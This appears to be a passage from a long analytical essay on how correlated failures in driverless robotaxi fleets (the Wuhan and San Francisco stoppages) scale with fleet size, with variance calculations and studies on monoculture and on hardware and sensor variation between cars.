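China was already preparing a mandatory national safety standard for automated driving systems (ADS). The June 2026 draft contained a rule directly relevant to Wuhan. As 凤凰网 summarised it, when communication is unstable or remote assistance fails, the ADS must use its onboard system to carry out a reasonable control strategy and cannot leave the problem to remote staff. The draft was open for comment from 17 to 24 June, according to 新华网's *事关自动驾驶系统安全 相关国标进一步征求意见* (2026).

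The authorities have since approved the standard as GB 44721-2026, and it takes effect on 1 July 2027. *自动驾驶系统安全要求国家标准发布* (唐 and 周, 2026), a Xinhua report, lists the standard's main requirements but does not mention the rule on communication, so it is unclear whether the final version keeps the draft's wording.

The rule's effect depends largely on what counts as "reasonable". A car that loses its connection and stops in the middle lane has also acted on its own, so the rule would prevent another stoppage like the one in Wuhan only if inspectors expect more, such as driving on to the next exit or hard shoulder. A system that steers from its own sensors seems well able to do that, as long as the operator has not made the connection a condition for driving.

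After the San Francisco blackout, Missy Cummings of George Mason University argued that regulators should control how operators use remote assistance, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025). SFMTA asked the state for a broader rule requiring operators to test emergency plans with the city and extend them as their fleets grow.

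### How many stalled cars would cut up a city

The number of stalled cars matters because two side by side block a two-lane street that one would leave passable. In *Cyber-physical risks of hacked Internet-connected vehicles*, Vivek, Yanni and colleagues (2019) calculated how quickly such blockages become common as more cars stall. They considered hackers disabling many connected cars at once, but the calculation is the same for any other cause.

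Take a road one kilometre long with two lanes in the same direction. Vivek and colleagues assume that a third car cannot weave between two stalled cars in neighbouring lanes if their centres are less than 14 metres apart along the road, which is twice the space a car occupies in dense traffic. If both cars stop at random places, the chance of this is

p = (14/1000) × (2 − 14/1000) ≈ 0.028

With n stalled cars in each lane there are n² such pairs, and the chance that at least one pair blocks the road is

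P = 1 − (1 − p)^(n²)

With one stalled car in each lane, P is about 3%. With three it is 22%, with six 64% and with 13 about 99%. Doubling the stalled cars in each lane from three to six almost triples the risk, because the number of pairs grows with the square of n. A wider road is blocked only by a whole row of badly placed cars, so it can stay open with more stalled cars in each lane. The general formula closely matched the team's traffic simulations and recorded positions of real cars on American roads.

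Vivek and colleagues then applied the formula to a map of Manhattan. They closed each street at random according to its probability of being blocked and checked which junctions drivers could still travel between. At about 13 stalled cars per kilometre of lane, the street network broke into separate pieces of similar size. That density is roughly 10% of the cars that would fit on Manhattan's streets, or 30% of those on the road in moderate traffic. Disruptive jams began at around five stalled cars per kilometre. With fewer than about 2,500 stalled cars in total, over 95% of the streets stayed open. In one run, however, 2,500 cars closed more than 70% of the streets in the neighbourhood just south of Central Park.

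San Francisco had 829 Waymo cars in the blackout area over 11 hours, but only some of them were stopped at any one time. Wuhan had about 100. Neither fleet came close to the scale at which a city would break apart in this model, but a city with tens of thousands of robotaxis could reach it.

The model may still underestimate the trouble that a smaller number of stalled cars can cause, because it spreads them evenly and at random. Vivek and colleagues left out junctions because a random blockage would hardly ever fall exactly on one. In a blackout, the cars stop at junctions because the signals there are dark, and one car at a junction can obstruct two streets. They also arrive in groups. A photograph in the taxi drivers' filing shows at least ten Waymo cars in a line on a single San Francisco street. The model may also overestimate the trouble in one respect, because its stalled cars never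 move again, whereas nearly all of the San Francisco cars drove on once they had an answer.

To limit the danger, Vivek and colleagues suggest dividing connected cars among separate networks. If a city had 20 networks, each serving 5% of the connected cars, the failure of any one would have less than a 10% chance of breaking up the street network. A robotaxi company could similarly divide its cars among separate cloud servers, so that a fault stops only part of its fleet.

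Dividing the remote assistance staff in the same way could do harm. In the earlier example, suppose that San Francisco had a fifth of Waymo's cars and its own fifth of the agents, 14 people. They could answer only four requests a minute beyond their normal load, so clearing the same surge of 600 requests would take nearly two and a half hours instead of 25 minutes. Cars in other cities would be unaffected, but the streets around the dark signals would stay blocked for much longer.

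## How correlation changes the distribution of incidents

Two robotaxi fleets can have the same number of failures over time but affect a city quite differently. In one, about one car fails each day. In the other, no car fails for nearly three years, and then 1,000 fail in a day. Both fleets average one failure a day, but the second has a much higher variance, which is the average squared distance between a day's count and the mean. Correlation between cars does not change the mean, but it can increase the variance a thousandfold.

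### The variance of a day's failures

Take a fleet of n cars, each of which fails on a given day with probability p. Let X be 1 for a car that fails that day and 0 for a car that does not, so that the number of failures, S, is the sum of all the Xs. The mean of a sum is the sum of the means, whether or not the cars have anything to do with one another:

mean of S = np

The variance of X for a single car is p(1 − p). The variance of the sum includes one such term for each car, plus a covariance for every ordered pair of different cars. Covariance measures how far two cars' failures go together. Here it equals r × p(1 − p), where r is the correlation between any two cars: 0 if they fail independently and 1 if they always fail together. There are n(n − 1) ordered pairs, so

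variance of S = np(1 − p) + n(n − 1) × r × p(1 − p) = np(1 − p)[1 + (n − 1)r]

The correlation r does not affect the mean number of incidents, but it is multiplied by n − 1 in the variance, so a correlation too weak to notice between two cars can account for most of the variance in a large fleet. With r = 0.001, the variance for ten cars is about 1% higher than it would be if they failed independently. For 4,000 cars, it is about five times as high. If some pairs are more closely correlated than others, the formula still holds with r as the average over all pairs.

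### A fleet of 4,000 cars

Suppose 4,000 cars share a latent defect. On one day in 1,000, a trigger reaches the fleet and each car fails with probability 0.25, independently of the others. On all other days, no car fails. These numbers are illustrative and much harsher than anything in Waymo's recall filings, where the worst dated day involved about one car in 550.

Each car's chance of failing on a random day is p = 0.001 × 0.25 = 0.00025, so the mean for the fleet is 4,000 × 0.00025 = 1 failure a day.

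If the cars failed independently with the same p, the variance would be 0.99975, or about 1. There would be no failures on 37% of days, one failure on another 37%, and three or more on 8%. A day with ten or more failures would come about once in 25,000 years.

With the shared defect, the probability that two particular cars both fail on the same day is 0.001 × 0.25² = 0.0000625. Subtracting p², the probability under independence, gives the covariance, and dividing that by p(1 − p) gives r ≈ 0.2498. The variance is then

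0.99975 × (1 + 3,999 × 0.2498) ≈ 1,000

A second calculation gives the same answer and splits the variance into its two sources. On a defect day, the count has a variance of 4,000 × 0.25 × 0.75 = 750. Only one day in 1,000 is a defect day, so this adds 0.75 to the total. The expected count is 1,000 on a defect day and 0 on any other, and this difference adds 1,000² × 0.001 × 0.999 = 999, for a total of 999.75.

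Nearly all of the variance therefore comes from whether a given day is a defect day, and very little from which cars fail on it. Even if small hardware differences determined exactly which quarter of the cars fail on a defect day, the variance would only drop from 999.75 to 999. To have a larger effect, they would have to lower the fraction of cars that fail on a defect day (0.25) or make some cars' defect days fall on different dates from the others'.

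### Splitting the fleet into four hardware classes

If the fleet is divided into four hardware classes of 1,000 cars each, every class still has one defect day in 1,000, but the defect days are independent across classes. This is a best case, because real hardware differences may not produce that independence.

Each class has a mean of 0.25 failures a day, so the fleet's mean is still 1. The variance for one class is 62.625, of which 0.1875 comes from chance variation in how many cars fail on a defect day and 250² × 0.001 × 0.999 = 62.4375 comes from whether a defect day occurs. The classes' counts are independent, so their variances add, and the fleet's variance is 4 × 62.625 = 250.5, a quarter of what it was.

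A typical bad day shrinks from 1,000 failures to 250. Bad days become about four times as frequent, occurring about once in 250 days instead of once in 1,000, because any of the four classes can have one. Two classes have one on the same day about once in 457 years. The total number of failures stays the same, but they are spread over four smaller bad days at different times instead of one very bad day.

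Halving the chance that a car fails on a defect day, from 0.25 to 0.125, would also reduce the unsplit fleet's variance to about 250. It would halve the mean too, so if both cost the same, a company should repair the software rather than split the fleet.

### When the classes share most of their defects

The benefit shrinks quickly if the classes share defect days. Suppose each class still has one defect day in 1,000, but 90% of these are common to all four. The probability of a day with about 1,000 failures is then 0.0009, and the probability that a given class has a defect day of its own, with about 250 failures, is about 0.0001. The mean is 0.0009 × 1,000 + 4 × 0.0001 × 250 = 1, and the variance is about 925.

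| | Independent cars | One shared driver | Four classes, independent defect days | Four classes, 90% of defect days in common |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean failures a day | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Variance | 1 | 1,000 | 250 | 925 |
| Typical bad day | 5 failures | 1,000 failures | 250 failures | 1,000 failures |
| Average gap between bad days | 270 days for 5 or more | 1,000 days | 250 days | 1,110 days |
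| Chance of more than 900 failures in a year | Practically none | 31% | 6% | 28% |

The last fleet also has a 250-failure day about once in 2,500 days, but it is otherwise hard to distinguish from a fleet with no split.

If c is the share of defect days that all classes have in common and k is the number of classes, then

variance ≈ 1,000 × [c + (1 − c)/k]

At c = 0.9, the variance stays at or above 900 however many classes there are. With two classes that have half their defect days in common, it is 750. Four classes halve the variance only if at most a third of their defect days are common. A company that wants less correlation should therefore focus more on making its classes different than on adding more of them.

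Training data has a large effect on c. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold, 2026) separates two causes of several models all making the same mistake. Suppose a company trains four driving models on the same logs and varies only the random choices, such as the starting weights. If the logs contain enough examples of a scene, some models may handle it well and others badly, so it is less likely that all four will fail. If the scene is missing from the logs, all four will probably fail on it, and training a fifth won't help.

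Only more data can fill this kind of gap. If a scene is so rare that the company expects one example in its logs, there is about a 37% chance that the logs contain none. With t times as much data, this chance falls to about e⁻ᵗ, so reducing it to 1% takes 4.6 times as much data, and reducing it to 0.1% takes 6.9 times as much. Cohen and colleagues prove a lower bound of this form for a simple classification problem chosen to be difficult, so the exact multiples may not apply to driving.

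Training several models on separate data would reduce shared failures more than training them all on the same data. If four models, each trained on its own full set of logs, get a scene wrong with probability 0.1 and their errors are independent, the chance that all four get it wrong is 0.1⁴, or one in 10,000. But a company with a fixed number of miles would have to divide them among the models, so each would learn from less data. Waymo pools its fleet's driving data, and a second model trained on that pool would probably have many of the same gaps as the first.

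### Why a larger fleet does not average the risk away

An insurer that covers many unrelated house fires can predict its yearly bill quite well, because good and bad luck cancel out. The same happens to independent failures in a growing fleet. Dividing S by n gives the share of the fleet that fails on a day, and the variance of that share is

p(1 − p) × [1/n + (1 − 1/n)r]

As the number of cars n grows, the 1/n term goes to zero and the variance of the share that fails approaches r × p(1 − p). Adding more cars cannot reduce the variance below that level.

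In *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, Federal Reserve economists Nagaraj and Lee (2026) proved a similar result about the worst days for populations of AI agents that share one underlying model. They measured risk by expected shortfall, the average outcome over a chosen share of the worst cases. For the 4,000 cars, the worst 1% of days average 100 failures with a shared defect and 4.4 with independent failures. In a fleet ten times the size, with a mean of ten failures a day, the worst 1% of days average only 19 failures if failures are independent, less than twice the mean. With the shared defect, they average 1,000, still 100 times the mean.

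Nagaraj and Lee compare this to the risk in a bank's loans. In a large portfolio, individual misfortunes such as illness or divorce average out, but a recession affects all the borrowers.

They also show that dividing a population into more independent parts never raises the expected shortfall and eventually brings it down to the mean. In the example, the benefit depends on how many of the worst days are averaged. The worst 1% of days average 100 failures both before and after the split into four classes, because all the failures happen within that 1%. A regulator who looked only at that average would see no benefit from the split. Over the worst 0.1% of days, the average falls from 1,000 to about 270.

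The theorem assumes that a shared shock hits about the same proportion of the population however large it gets. That assumption fits a faulty map change sent to every car, but it fits a closed freeway lane in the Bay Area much less well, because the closure doesn't affect cars in Phoenix. If Waymo grows mainly by adding cities, a local trigger will reach a shrinking share of its fleet, and part of the risk from such triggers will average out.

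Nagaraj and Lee found another source of correlation that does not require a shared model. Suppose the harm from each agent is a random part of its own plus a fraction λ of the average harm from the others. The population's average harm is then 1/(1 − λ) times what it would otherwise be, so λ = 0.5 doubles it. If λ is constant, a large population settles at this higher level. But if λ rises under stress, harm increases across the whole population on the same day, even if every agent runs a different model. The queue for remote staff during the San Francisco blackout probably had a similar effect, regardless of each car's hardware.

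### When the spread matters

For several reasons, the harm from a failure may depend on what else happens that day. If it didn't, expected harm would depend only on the mean number of failures, and a company could ignore correlation and concentrate on reducing failures.

Some harm grows faster than the count, like the blocked streets in the Manhattan model, and a tow truck crew can only be in one place. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a day with S failures does S + S²/100 units of harm, so that a single failure costs little more than one unit and 1,000 failures on one day cost 11,000. The average harm is then the mean plus a hundredth of the variance and of the squared mean:

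| | Average harm a day |
|---|---|
| Independent cars | 1.02 |
| One shared driver | 11.0 |
| Four classes, independent defect days | 3.5 |
| Four classes, 90% of defect days in common | 10.3 |

All four fleets average the same number of failures, so a safety comparison in failures per mile would rank them equal. But the fleet with a shared driver does nearly 11 times as much harm as the fleet of independent cars.

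Splitting a fleet may also make things worse if harm stops rising once failures pass a certain number. Suppose a city can clear 100 stalled cars in an evening, and any larger number causes the same gridlock. Both 1,000 failures and 250 failures exceed that limit, so splitting the fleet increases gridlock from one day in 1,000 to one in 250. If the city could clear 300 cars, the same split would prevent nearly all gridlock. Anyone proposing to split a fleet therefore needs to know roughly how many stalled cars the city can clear.

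A company's finances have a similar limit. If we again assume a figure, $100,000 per failure, the average bill is $36.5 million a year for every fleet in the example. With independent failures, the bill would stay close to that average each year, and the company could pay it out of fares. With one shared driver, about 69% of years cost nothing and the rest cost $100 million or more. A company that could survive a bill of at most $90 million in a year would have a 31% chance of exceeding that limit in any given year. Four independent classes reduce this chance to 6%, but four classes that share 90% of their defect days reduce it only to 28%.

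The effect on public trust is harder to quantify. Jonathan Adkins, who heads the Governors Highway Safety Association, argued that people should judge driverless cars by data from millions of miles and not overreact to "a single viral video", according to Smart Cities Dive. This is good advice for judging the average incident rate, but 1,000 failures on one day are reasonable evidence of a fault in every car.

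It is less clear whether people would prefer one disastrous day or four bad ones. Smaller clusters are better if trust depends on the worst incident people remember, but if each newsworthy cluster does about the same damage, four classes do up to four times as much damage as one. California banned Waymo's freeway trips after about a dozen reported entries into closed lanes, with no injuries, which suggests that a company can lose permission to drive somewhere after even a small cluster.

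### What Waymo's crash record can reveal

The evidence on Waymo's mean crash rate is good and has strengthened as its cars have driven more miles. By the end of June 2026, they had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. Waymo claims 95% fewer crashes with serious or worse injuries, and 82% fewer with any injury, than average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. That is 55 fewer serious crashes, which implies about three where human drivers would have had 58. Waymo does not yet have enough miles for a separate result on deaths.

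The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US car insurers, reached a similar conclusion from earlier data. Its *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) covers about 50 million driverless miles between 2021 and 2024. After researchers removed duplicate reports and crashes too minor for a person to report to the police, Waymo's crash rate was 68% lower than that of human drivers, and its rate of crashes with injuries was 81% lower. The reduction ranged from 76% in Phoenix to 35% in San Francisco, but in Austin, where the sample was small, Waymo's rate was 4% higher. The underlying study, *Rise of the machines*, limits its results to the vehicles it examined, so they do not show how safe later software is.

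These figures are of little use for estimating the spread of incidents. Waymo's comparison combines all its software releases and covers only surface streets, not the freeways where its largest dated clusters occurred. It also counts only crashes, so it would include the closed-lane entries and the blackout stoppages only if they involved one.

A favourable mean also depends on the fleet not yet having had a very bad day. If a defect caused 55 serious crashes in one day, involving 1.2% of the cars in Waymo's November fleet, its total over 271.3 million miles would rise to the human level. Nothing in Waymo's record comes close to such a day.

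Waymo calculates its confidence intervals from a Poisson distribution, which assumes that crashes are independent events. That assumption is probably reasonable for most of the crashes in its data, such as another driver running into a stationary Waymo car. It works badly for a defect that is shared across the fleet but has not yet been triggered.

The 4,000-car fleet has a 37% chance of going 1,000 days without a defect day, which would give an analyst four million car-days with no failures. A standard rule sets the upper 95% limit on the rate of an event that has not occurred at three divided by the number of independent trials. If the analyst counts every car-day as a trial, the limit is 0.003 failures a day for the whole fleet, far below the true mean of 1. If the analyst instead counts days, because all the cars run the same model, there are only 1,000 trials and the limit is three defect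 days in 1,000. At 1,000 failures per defect day, that is three failures a day, which is above the true mean.

Salako and Zhao (2022) examined the same problem for successive runs of one system in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*. Software often fails on groups of similar inputs, so a car that enters difficult conditions may make several mistakes in a row. Salako and Zhao calculated the least confidence an assessor could justify after a test when unsure whether the runs were independent. They found that assuming independence was harmless in some cases but too optimistic in others.

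In some scenarios, a record with no failures justified less confidence than a record with a few. A few isolated failures among many successes are evidence that failures do not come in runs, while a record with no failures leaves open the possibility that they do.

Waymo's public crash data include the day of each crash, so outsiders can look for clustering. They could compare the variance of the daily counts with the mean, after adjusting for growth in mileage. The two should be about equal if crashes are independent, and a much larger variance would point to a shared cause. A ratio near 1 would suggest that the causes already at work are not producing clusters, but it would not rule out a shared defect that has not yet been triggered. Other companies do not publish their driverless mileage, as IIHS pointed out, so outsiders cannot calculate a mileage-adjusted mean for them.

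### Is uniformity bad in itself?

Researchers who study hiring and lending software use the term "algorithmic monoculture" for the use of one algorithm to make every decision of a certain type. The name comes from farming, where a single disease can destroy a harvest if every field has the same crop. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (Hedden and Raghavan, 2026) argues that this analogy is not enough to condemn algorithmic monoculture, and that uniformity is less harmful than its critics suppose.

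The best-known objection, from the philosopher Kathleen Creel and several co-authors, is that if all employers use one algorithm, it may shut the same people out of every job. Hedden and Raghavan reply that the number of jobs does not depend on the algorithm. With three candidates and two jobs, one person is left out whether the employers rank candidates identically or differently. If the rankings are random, each candidate has a one-in-three chance of being left out either way. One rejection also does not guarantee another, because the first employer hires its top choice and the runner-up moves to the top of the list.

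That reply doesn't work for robotaxis, because the number of cars that can fail on one day isn't fixed, and one car entering a closed lane doesn't prevent another from doing the same. Hedden and Raghavan acknowledge this limit. They give the example of film awards, where a shared ranking could give every prize to the same actor, and they leave fields such as medicine and criminal justice to later work.

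Some of their other arguments apply well to fleets. They point out that a single algorithm makes discrimination easier to find and remove, since the results can be traced to one ranking. Similarly, Waymo has only one driver to investigate and repair. They also warn that comparisons often exaggerate the benefits of variety by assuming that different decision-makers make independent mistakes. Human recruiters share a preference for attractive candidates, and algorithms learn from overlapping data. A fleet with four supposedly different drivers could benefit less than expected for the same reason, as in the 90% case.

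Their most constructive proposal is to combine many algorithms into one. In their simulations, employers chose among 1,000 candidates using imperfect estimates of each candidate's ability. Employers who all shared the same estimate hired the weakest candidates on average. Those with separate estimates did better, and those who all used the average of the separate estimates did best. This last group was also completely uniform, so the first group did worse because it had less information.

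For robotaxis, this suggests putting several independently built drivers in every car to check one another, instead of giving each class its own. Splitting the fleet leaves the mean at one failure a day. A good combination could also reduce the mean, because a defect in one driver would no longer be enough to make a car fail. But every car would need enough computing power to run all the drivers, which would be expensive, and Hedden and Raghavan doubt that such combinations are always practical.

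The objection Hedden and Raghavan find most compelling is about learning. In their example, people choose between two options with unknown success rates, and each person picks whichever has done better so far. If everyone shares the same information, an early run of bad luck can turn them all away from the better option for good. They prove that, over a long enough period, this happens less often if people learn in separate groups. A fleet that trains on its own driving could have the same trouble, because if the shared driver wrongly avoids a manoeuvre, no car will gather the experience that would correct it. Simulation makes this less likely, and Hedden and Raghavan note that even a little random variation in behaviour can be enough to prevent it.

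They are also fairly optimistic about markets. Kleinberg and Raghavan showed earlier that employers can each be right to choose the most accurate shared algorithm and still hire worse people overall than if they had all used their own. In later models, the loss is limited because an employer with independent information can find good candidates whom its rivals overlook.

Robotaxi companies have little incentive to use different driving models. If several of them could license the model with the fewest crashes per mile, each would have good reason to choose it, and the average crash rate would fall in every city. A company that chose a slightly worse model would have more crashes of its own, while much of the benefit of failing on a different day from its rivals would go to ambulances and other road users. Competition therefore seems unlikely to produce much variety unless cities or regulators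 ask for it.

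## One set of weights on differing chips and sensors

No two cars in a fleet are physically identical. One camera may point a fraction of a degree too far left, one lidar may be older than the rest, and cars from a later production run may have a different chip. If these differences made cars respond differently to the same scene, a fleet with identical weights would gain some of the benefit of separate drivers without extra work. This benefit would have to come from a lower f, the share of cars that respond wrongly to a trigger.

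### Why two chips can give different sums

A computer that runs a neural network rounds each result to a limited number of digits, so the order in which it adds numbers can change the sum. For example, a computer that keeps three significant digits and adds 100, 0.4 and 0.4 from left to right rounds 100.4 to 100, adds the second 0.4 and rounds to 100 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and 100.8 rounds to 101.

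Real chips keep more digits, but they add thousands of numbers at a time, and each design groups them to suit its own circuits. In *Hardware-Triggered Backdoors*, Möller, Imgrund and colleagues (2026) used two NVIDIA processors to run a calculation equivalent to adding 10,000 copies of 0.0001. The exact answer is 1. The A100 produced 0.99999994 and the newer H100 produced 0.99999905, a difference of less than one part in a million.

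Two chips of the same design running the same program normally add numbers in the same order and get identical results. Many car computers also do much of their work in 8-bit integers to save time and power, and integers give the same total in any order. Chip arithmetic is therefore probably the smallest source of variation between cars in the same hardware class, and it may cause none.

### How close a decision has to be

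A small rounding difference between chips affects the car's behaviour only if it changes which action scores highest, assuming the car takes that action. Suppose the network gives "leave the lane" a score of 2.3100 and "stay in the lane" a score of 2.3099. On a chip whose rounding raises the second score by 0.0002, to 2.3101, the car stays in the lane instead of leaving it. If the scores had been 0.02 apart, the same rounding error would not have changed the car's action.

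Tadisetty (2025), in *On the Structure of Floating-Point Noise in Batch-Invariant GPU Matrix Multiplication*, gives a formula for the chance of such a flip. It assumes that the errors in the two scores are independent and follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. For a margin Δ,

P(flip) = Φ(−Δ / (σ√2))

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x. The √2 appears because both scores have errors. Tadisetty measured σ = 0.00117 for bfloat16, a common 16-bit number format, which gives these chances:

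| Margin between the two scores | Chance of a flip |
|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 48% |
| 0.001 | 27% |
| 0.005 | 0.13% |
| 0.02 | Practically none |

A near-tie is almost a coin toss, but a margin only a few times larger than the rounding error is already safe.

### Measurements on processors

Tadisetty compared the formula with results from an NVIDIA processor. In each of 10,000 trials, the processor multiplied random numbers to produce 1,024 scores, once for a single input and once with the same input in a batch of 16. Batching changes the order of addition, so the scores differed slightly, but the same score came out highest in every trial. The formula had predicted that a different score would come out highest about 136 times in bfloat16 and 17 times in float16, a 16-bit format with finer steps.

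Tadisetty attributes this to rounding errors that tend to move many scores together, which leaves the gaps between them unchanged. This explanation fits float16 better than bfloat16. Covariance between different scores made up 47% of the total in float16 but only 9% in bfloat16, even though the prediction was further off in bfloat16.

The test used neither a trained model nor two different chips, so it is weak evidence about cars. Zero flips in 10,000 trials is also compatible with a true rate of up to about three in 10,000. A car that makes ten decisions a second makes 36,000 an hour, and about 11 of those would flip if the true rate were three in 10,000. Most of these flips would be harmless, because the car decides again a tenth of a second later.

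Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026) compared different chips in *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*, though with language models. They ran three models on four sets of maths and science questions, using three types of NVIDIA processor, and had the models always pick the most likely next token (a word or part of one). With 16-bit arithmetic, between 31% and 100% of the answers in each test differed between at least two of the processors. With 32-bit arithmetic, at most 0.51% did.

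The 16-bit figures look alarming mainly because the answers are long. Cooper and colleagues measured typical margins of between 4 and 19 units on a logarithmic scale, and changing the processor typically shifted the margin by about 0.06. Only around 1% of tokens had a margin below 0.1. These figures imply that very roughly 0.3% of token choices would flip. One flip is enough to change the rest of the answer, and at 0.3% per token, 45% of 200-token answers and 95% of 1,000-token answers would contain at least one.

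Driving is also a long chain of decisions, and an early difference changes what the cameras see next. But a car keeps observing the road, so if it drifts ten centimetres to the left, it detects the lane markings and steers back. Two cars approaching the same cones could therefore follow slightly different paths and both end up in the closed lane, just as two differently worded answers can contain the same mistake.

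Larger differences appear between chips from different manufacturers. In *Mind the Gap*, Wen, Ma and colleagues (2025) assembled 100,000 artificial networks from pieces of about 4,000 real ones and ran them with random inputs on processors from five makers. About 88,000 ran on all five. Outputs differed from NVIDIA's by more than a small tolerance in 0.2% of networks on AMD's processor, 0.4% on Intel's, 5.1% on Huawei's and 14.1% on an Apple Mac.

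These percentages count numerical mismatches, and Wen and colleagues did not test whether any decision changed. Many of the mismatches did not come from rounding. The team found 13 faulty operations on Huawei's platform and 11 on the Mac. One of the Mac operations, which adds padding around a block of data, corrupted existing values when the padding was very large. Chip makers would want to fix faults like these, so the faults are not a reliable source of lasting variety.

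Analogue chips would vary more than any of these. They can store each weight as an electrical property of a memory cell, such as its conductance, and no two cells are made exactly alike. Two cars given the same weights file would effectively run slightly different networks, and the differences could change as the cells aged. However, errors across many cells partly cancel. If each weight were off by about 2% at random, a sum of 1,000 similar weight-input products would be off by only about 2%/√1000, or 0.06%. The stored weights would also scatter around the same learned values, so every car would still share the gaps left by scenes missing from the training data.

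### Cameras matter more than processors

A small change to the input can have a much larger effect than a change of processor. Cooper and colleagues discovered this by accident when a series of tests ran past midnight, which changed the date inserted into one language model's instructions. Up to 38% of answers then differed between processors that otherwise agreed completely.

For a car, the input comes from its sensors. An older experiment on phones separated the effect of the camera from that of the processor. Cidon, Pergament and colleagues (2020), in *Characterizing and Taming Model Instability Across Edge Devices*, placed five phones in front of a computer screen in a dark room and had them photograph the same pictures of bottles, purses and backpacks from five angles. They ran one image classifier, with fixed weights, on the resulting 68,125 photos. They called a picture unstable if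 the classifier was right with at least one phone's photo and wrong with at least one other's. Further experiments isolated the possible causes:

| What differed | Unstable pictures |
|---|---|
| The whole camera, across five phones | 14–17% |
| The software that turns raw sensor readings into a picture | 14% |
| The file format | 9.7% |
| The strength of JPEG compression | 7.6% |
| The processor and operating system, with the same JPEG files | 0.64% |
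| The processor and operating system, with the same PNG files | None |

Even the 0.64% came from image decoding rather than the network's arithmetic. Two of the five phones decoded the JPEG files into slightly different pixels. The instability disappeared with PNG files, which store every pixel exactly.

The 14–17% instability is weak evidence that hardware differences protect a fleet, because the phones mostly failed on the same pictures. The classifier was right on only 59–64% of photos from any one phone. If the five phones had failed independently, about 90% of pictures would have been unstable, and all five would have been wrong on fewer than 1%. With an average accuracy of 62% and 15% of pictures unstable, all five must have been wrong on between 26% and 35%. At least two thirds of an average phone's mistakes were on pictures that all five got wrong.

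Those phones came from five manufacturers and had different lenses, sensors and image software. Cars in one hardware class have the same parts, so they should vary much less.

Engineers also try to remove this variation. Cidon and colleagues trained the classifier to give similar outputs for a Samsung photo and an iPhone photo of the same object, which cut the instability between the two phones from 7.2% to 3.9% and slightly improved accuracy. A driving model trained on data from thousands of cars presumably gets similar training, because the data includes the same kinds of scene recorded by many slightly different cameras.

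### Calibration, dirt and ageing

Calibration records where each sensor points. If a camera is off by 0.1 degrees, an object 100 metres ahead appears about 17 centimetres to one side of its true position, which could place a cone on the wrong side of a lane line. The error shrinks as the car approaches, to 3.5 centimetres at 20 metres, so a small calibration error is more likely to delay the right response than to prevent it. At freeway speed, though, a delay may be enough to put the car in a closed lane.

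Dirt and ageing reduce what a sensor can detect. Mud on a lens hides part of the scene, and a lidar with a weakened laser receives fewer reflections from distant objects. Waymo's cars have overlapping cameras, lidars and radars, so the other sensors can often make up for one that is slightly worse. This overlap makes the cars safer, but it also means a difference in one sensor affects the final decision less.

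These differences do not always occur independently either, so they can trigger failures in many cars at once. A storm can spray every car in a city with dirty water within the same hour, and low sun shines into the cameras of every car heading west. Cars built in the same month have sensors of the same age.

### Several cars of the same model

The evidence from actual driving comes from driver-assistance systems, which require a person to stay ready to take over. In *Evaluating the Reliability of Tesla Model 3 Driver Assist Functions*, Bauchwitz and Cummings (2020) rented three 2018 Model 3s and put each through the same tests about ten times. One test imitated a construction site, with a painted line that directed traffic into the next lane and seven cones across the old one. In another, the driver nudged the steering wheel so that the car drifted towards the edge of the road.

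| | Car 1 | Car 2 | Car 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steered round the cones | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Sounded an alarm near the cones | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| Neither alarm nor steering when drifting out of its lane | 3 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 5 of 8 |
| Unsafe driving on the highway, per stretch between alerts | 0 of 62 | 7 of 23 | 0 of 64 |

In the cone test, one car failed every time and the other two never did. The test cannot isolate the effect of hardware, because the three cars did not all have the same software and may well have been running different weights. Car 2 also had a newer computer chip and all-wheel drive, and the report's text and appendix differ on which car had which software version.

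Car 2 also varied widely from run to run. In ten runs on a sharply curved track without lane markings, all with the same starting point and speed, it first asked the driver to take over within about 170 feet of the start of the curve in five runs and only after about 1,250 feet in the other five. Brightness may have contributed, but the statistical evidence was marginal. The owner reported that the car had previously driven erratically for an hour or two after fast charging and then improved. Because one car varied this much, ten runs of each of three cars are too few to establish how much of the remaining variation comes from differences between the cars.

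In a later experiment with a clearer result, Cummings, Bauchwitz and Kang (*ADAS Vision Risk Assessment*, 2022) tested three 2021 cars from each of two unnamed models. Each car drove at 40 mph towards an inflatable dummy in a shirt and jeans, which an assistant pulled across the track at walking pace. The dummy was just clear of the car's path when the car reached it.

All three Model A cars failed to detect the dummy in every one of 120 runs, so any small differences between their cameras did not affect the outcome. One would expect this if the system was far from recognising the dummy.

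The three Model B cars detected the dummy in 122 of 123 runs, but car B3 detected it much later. The dummy was on average 70 to 100 feet closer when it appeared on B3's display than on the other two, a delay of about a second and a half at 40 mph. B3 braked in only 50–60% of its runs, while the others braked almost every time. Cummings and colleagues suggested that a badly calibrated camera might explain some of the variation they had seen in a separate highway test, but they did not check this. A difference in software is also possible.

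Each Model B car also accelerated towards the dummy once, in an otherwise ordinary run. These three events differed in order and timing and seem to have been isolated mistakes, which a fleet can average out.

Other researchers found much less variation. *High-Speed FCW & AEB Testing of Tesla Model 3's Across Software Updates* (Harrington and Nagarajan, 2025) reported consistent and repeatable collision warnings across 148 tests of five Model 3 cars. The cars approached stationary vehicles at 35 to 80 mph, by day and by night. The tests covered several software versions, including some from before and after Tesla switched from combined radar and cameras to cameras alone.

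The two sets of results are compatible if the decision margins differed. A stationary car straight ahead is familiar and fills more of the image as the vehicle approaches, so the decision may stay the same even if the sensors change. A row of cones that contradicts the lane markings is much more ambiguous.

### Which defects hardware variance can separate

The flip formula can be adapted to a fleet. For a given scene, let m be the amount by which the shared model favours the wrong action, measured on a typical car. If the model favours the right action, m is negative. Let s be the standard deviation of the shifts that hardware differences cause from one car to the next. If the shifts are independent and normally distributed, the share of cars that respond wrongly is

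f = Φ(m/s)

| m/s | Share of cars that fail | Chance that seven cars at the same closure all fail |
|---|---|---|
| −3 | 0.1% | Practically none |
| −1 | 16% | Practically none |
| 0 | 50% | 0.8% |
| 1 | 84% | 30% |
| 3 | 99.9% | 99% |

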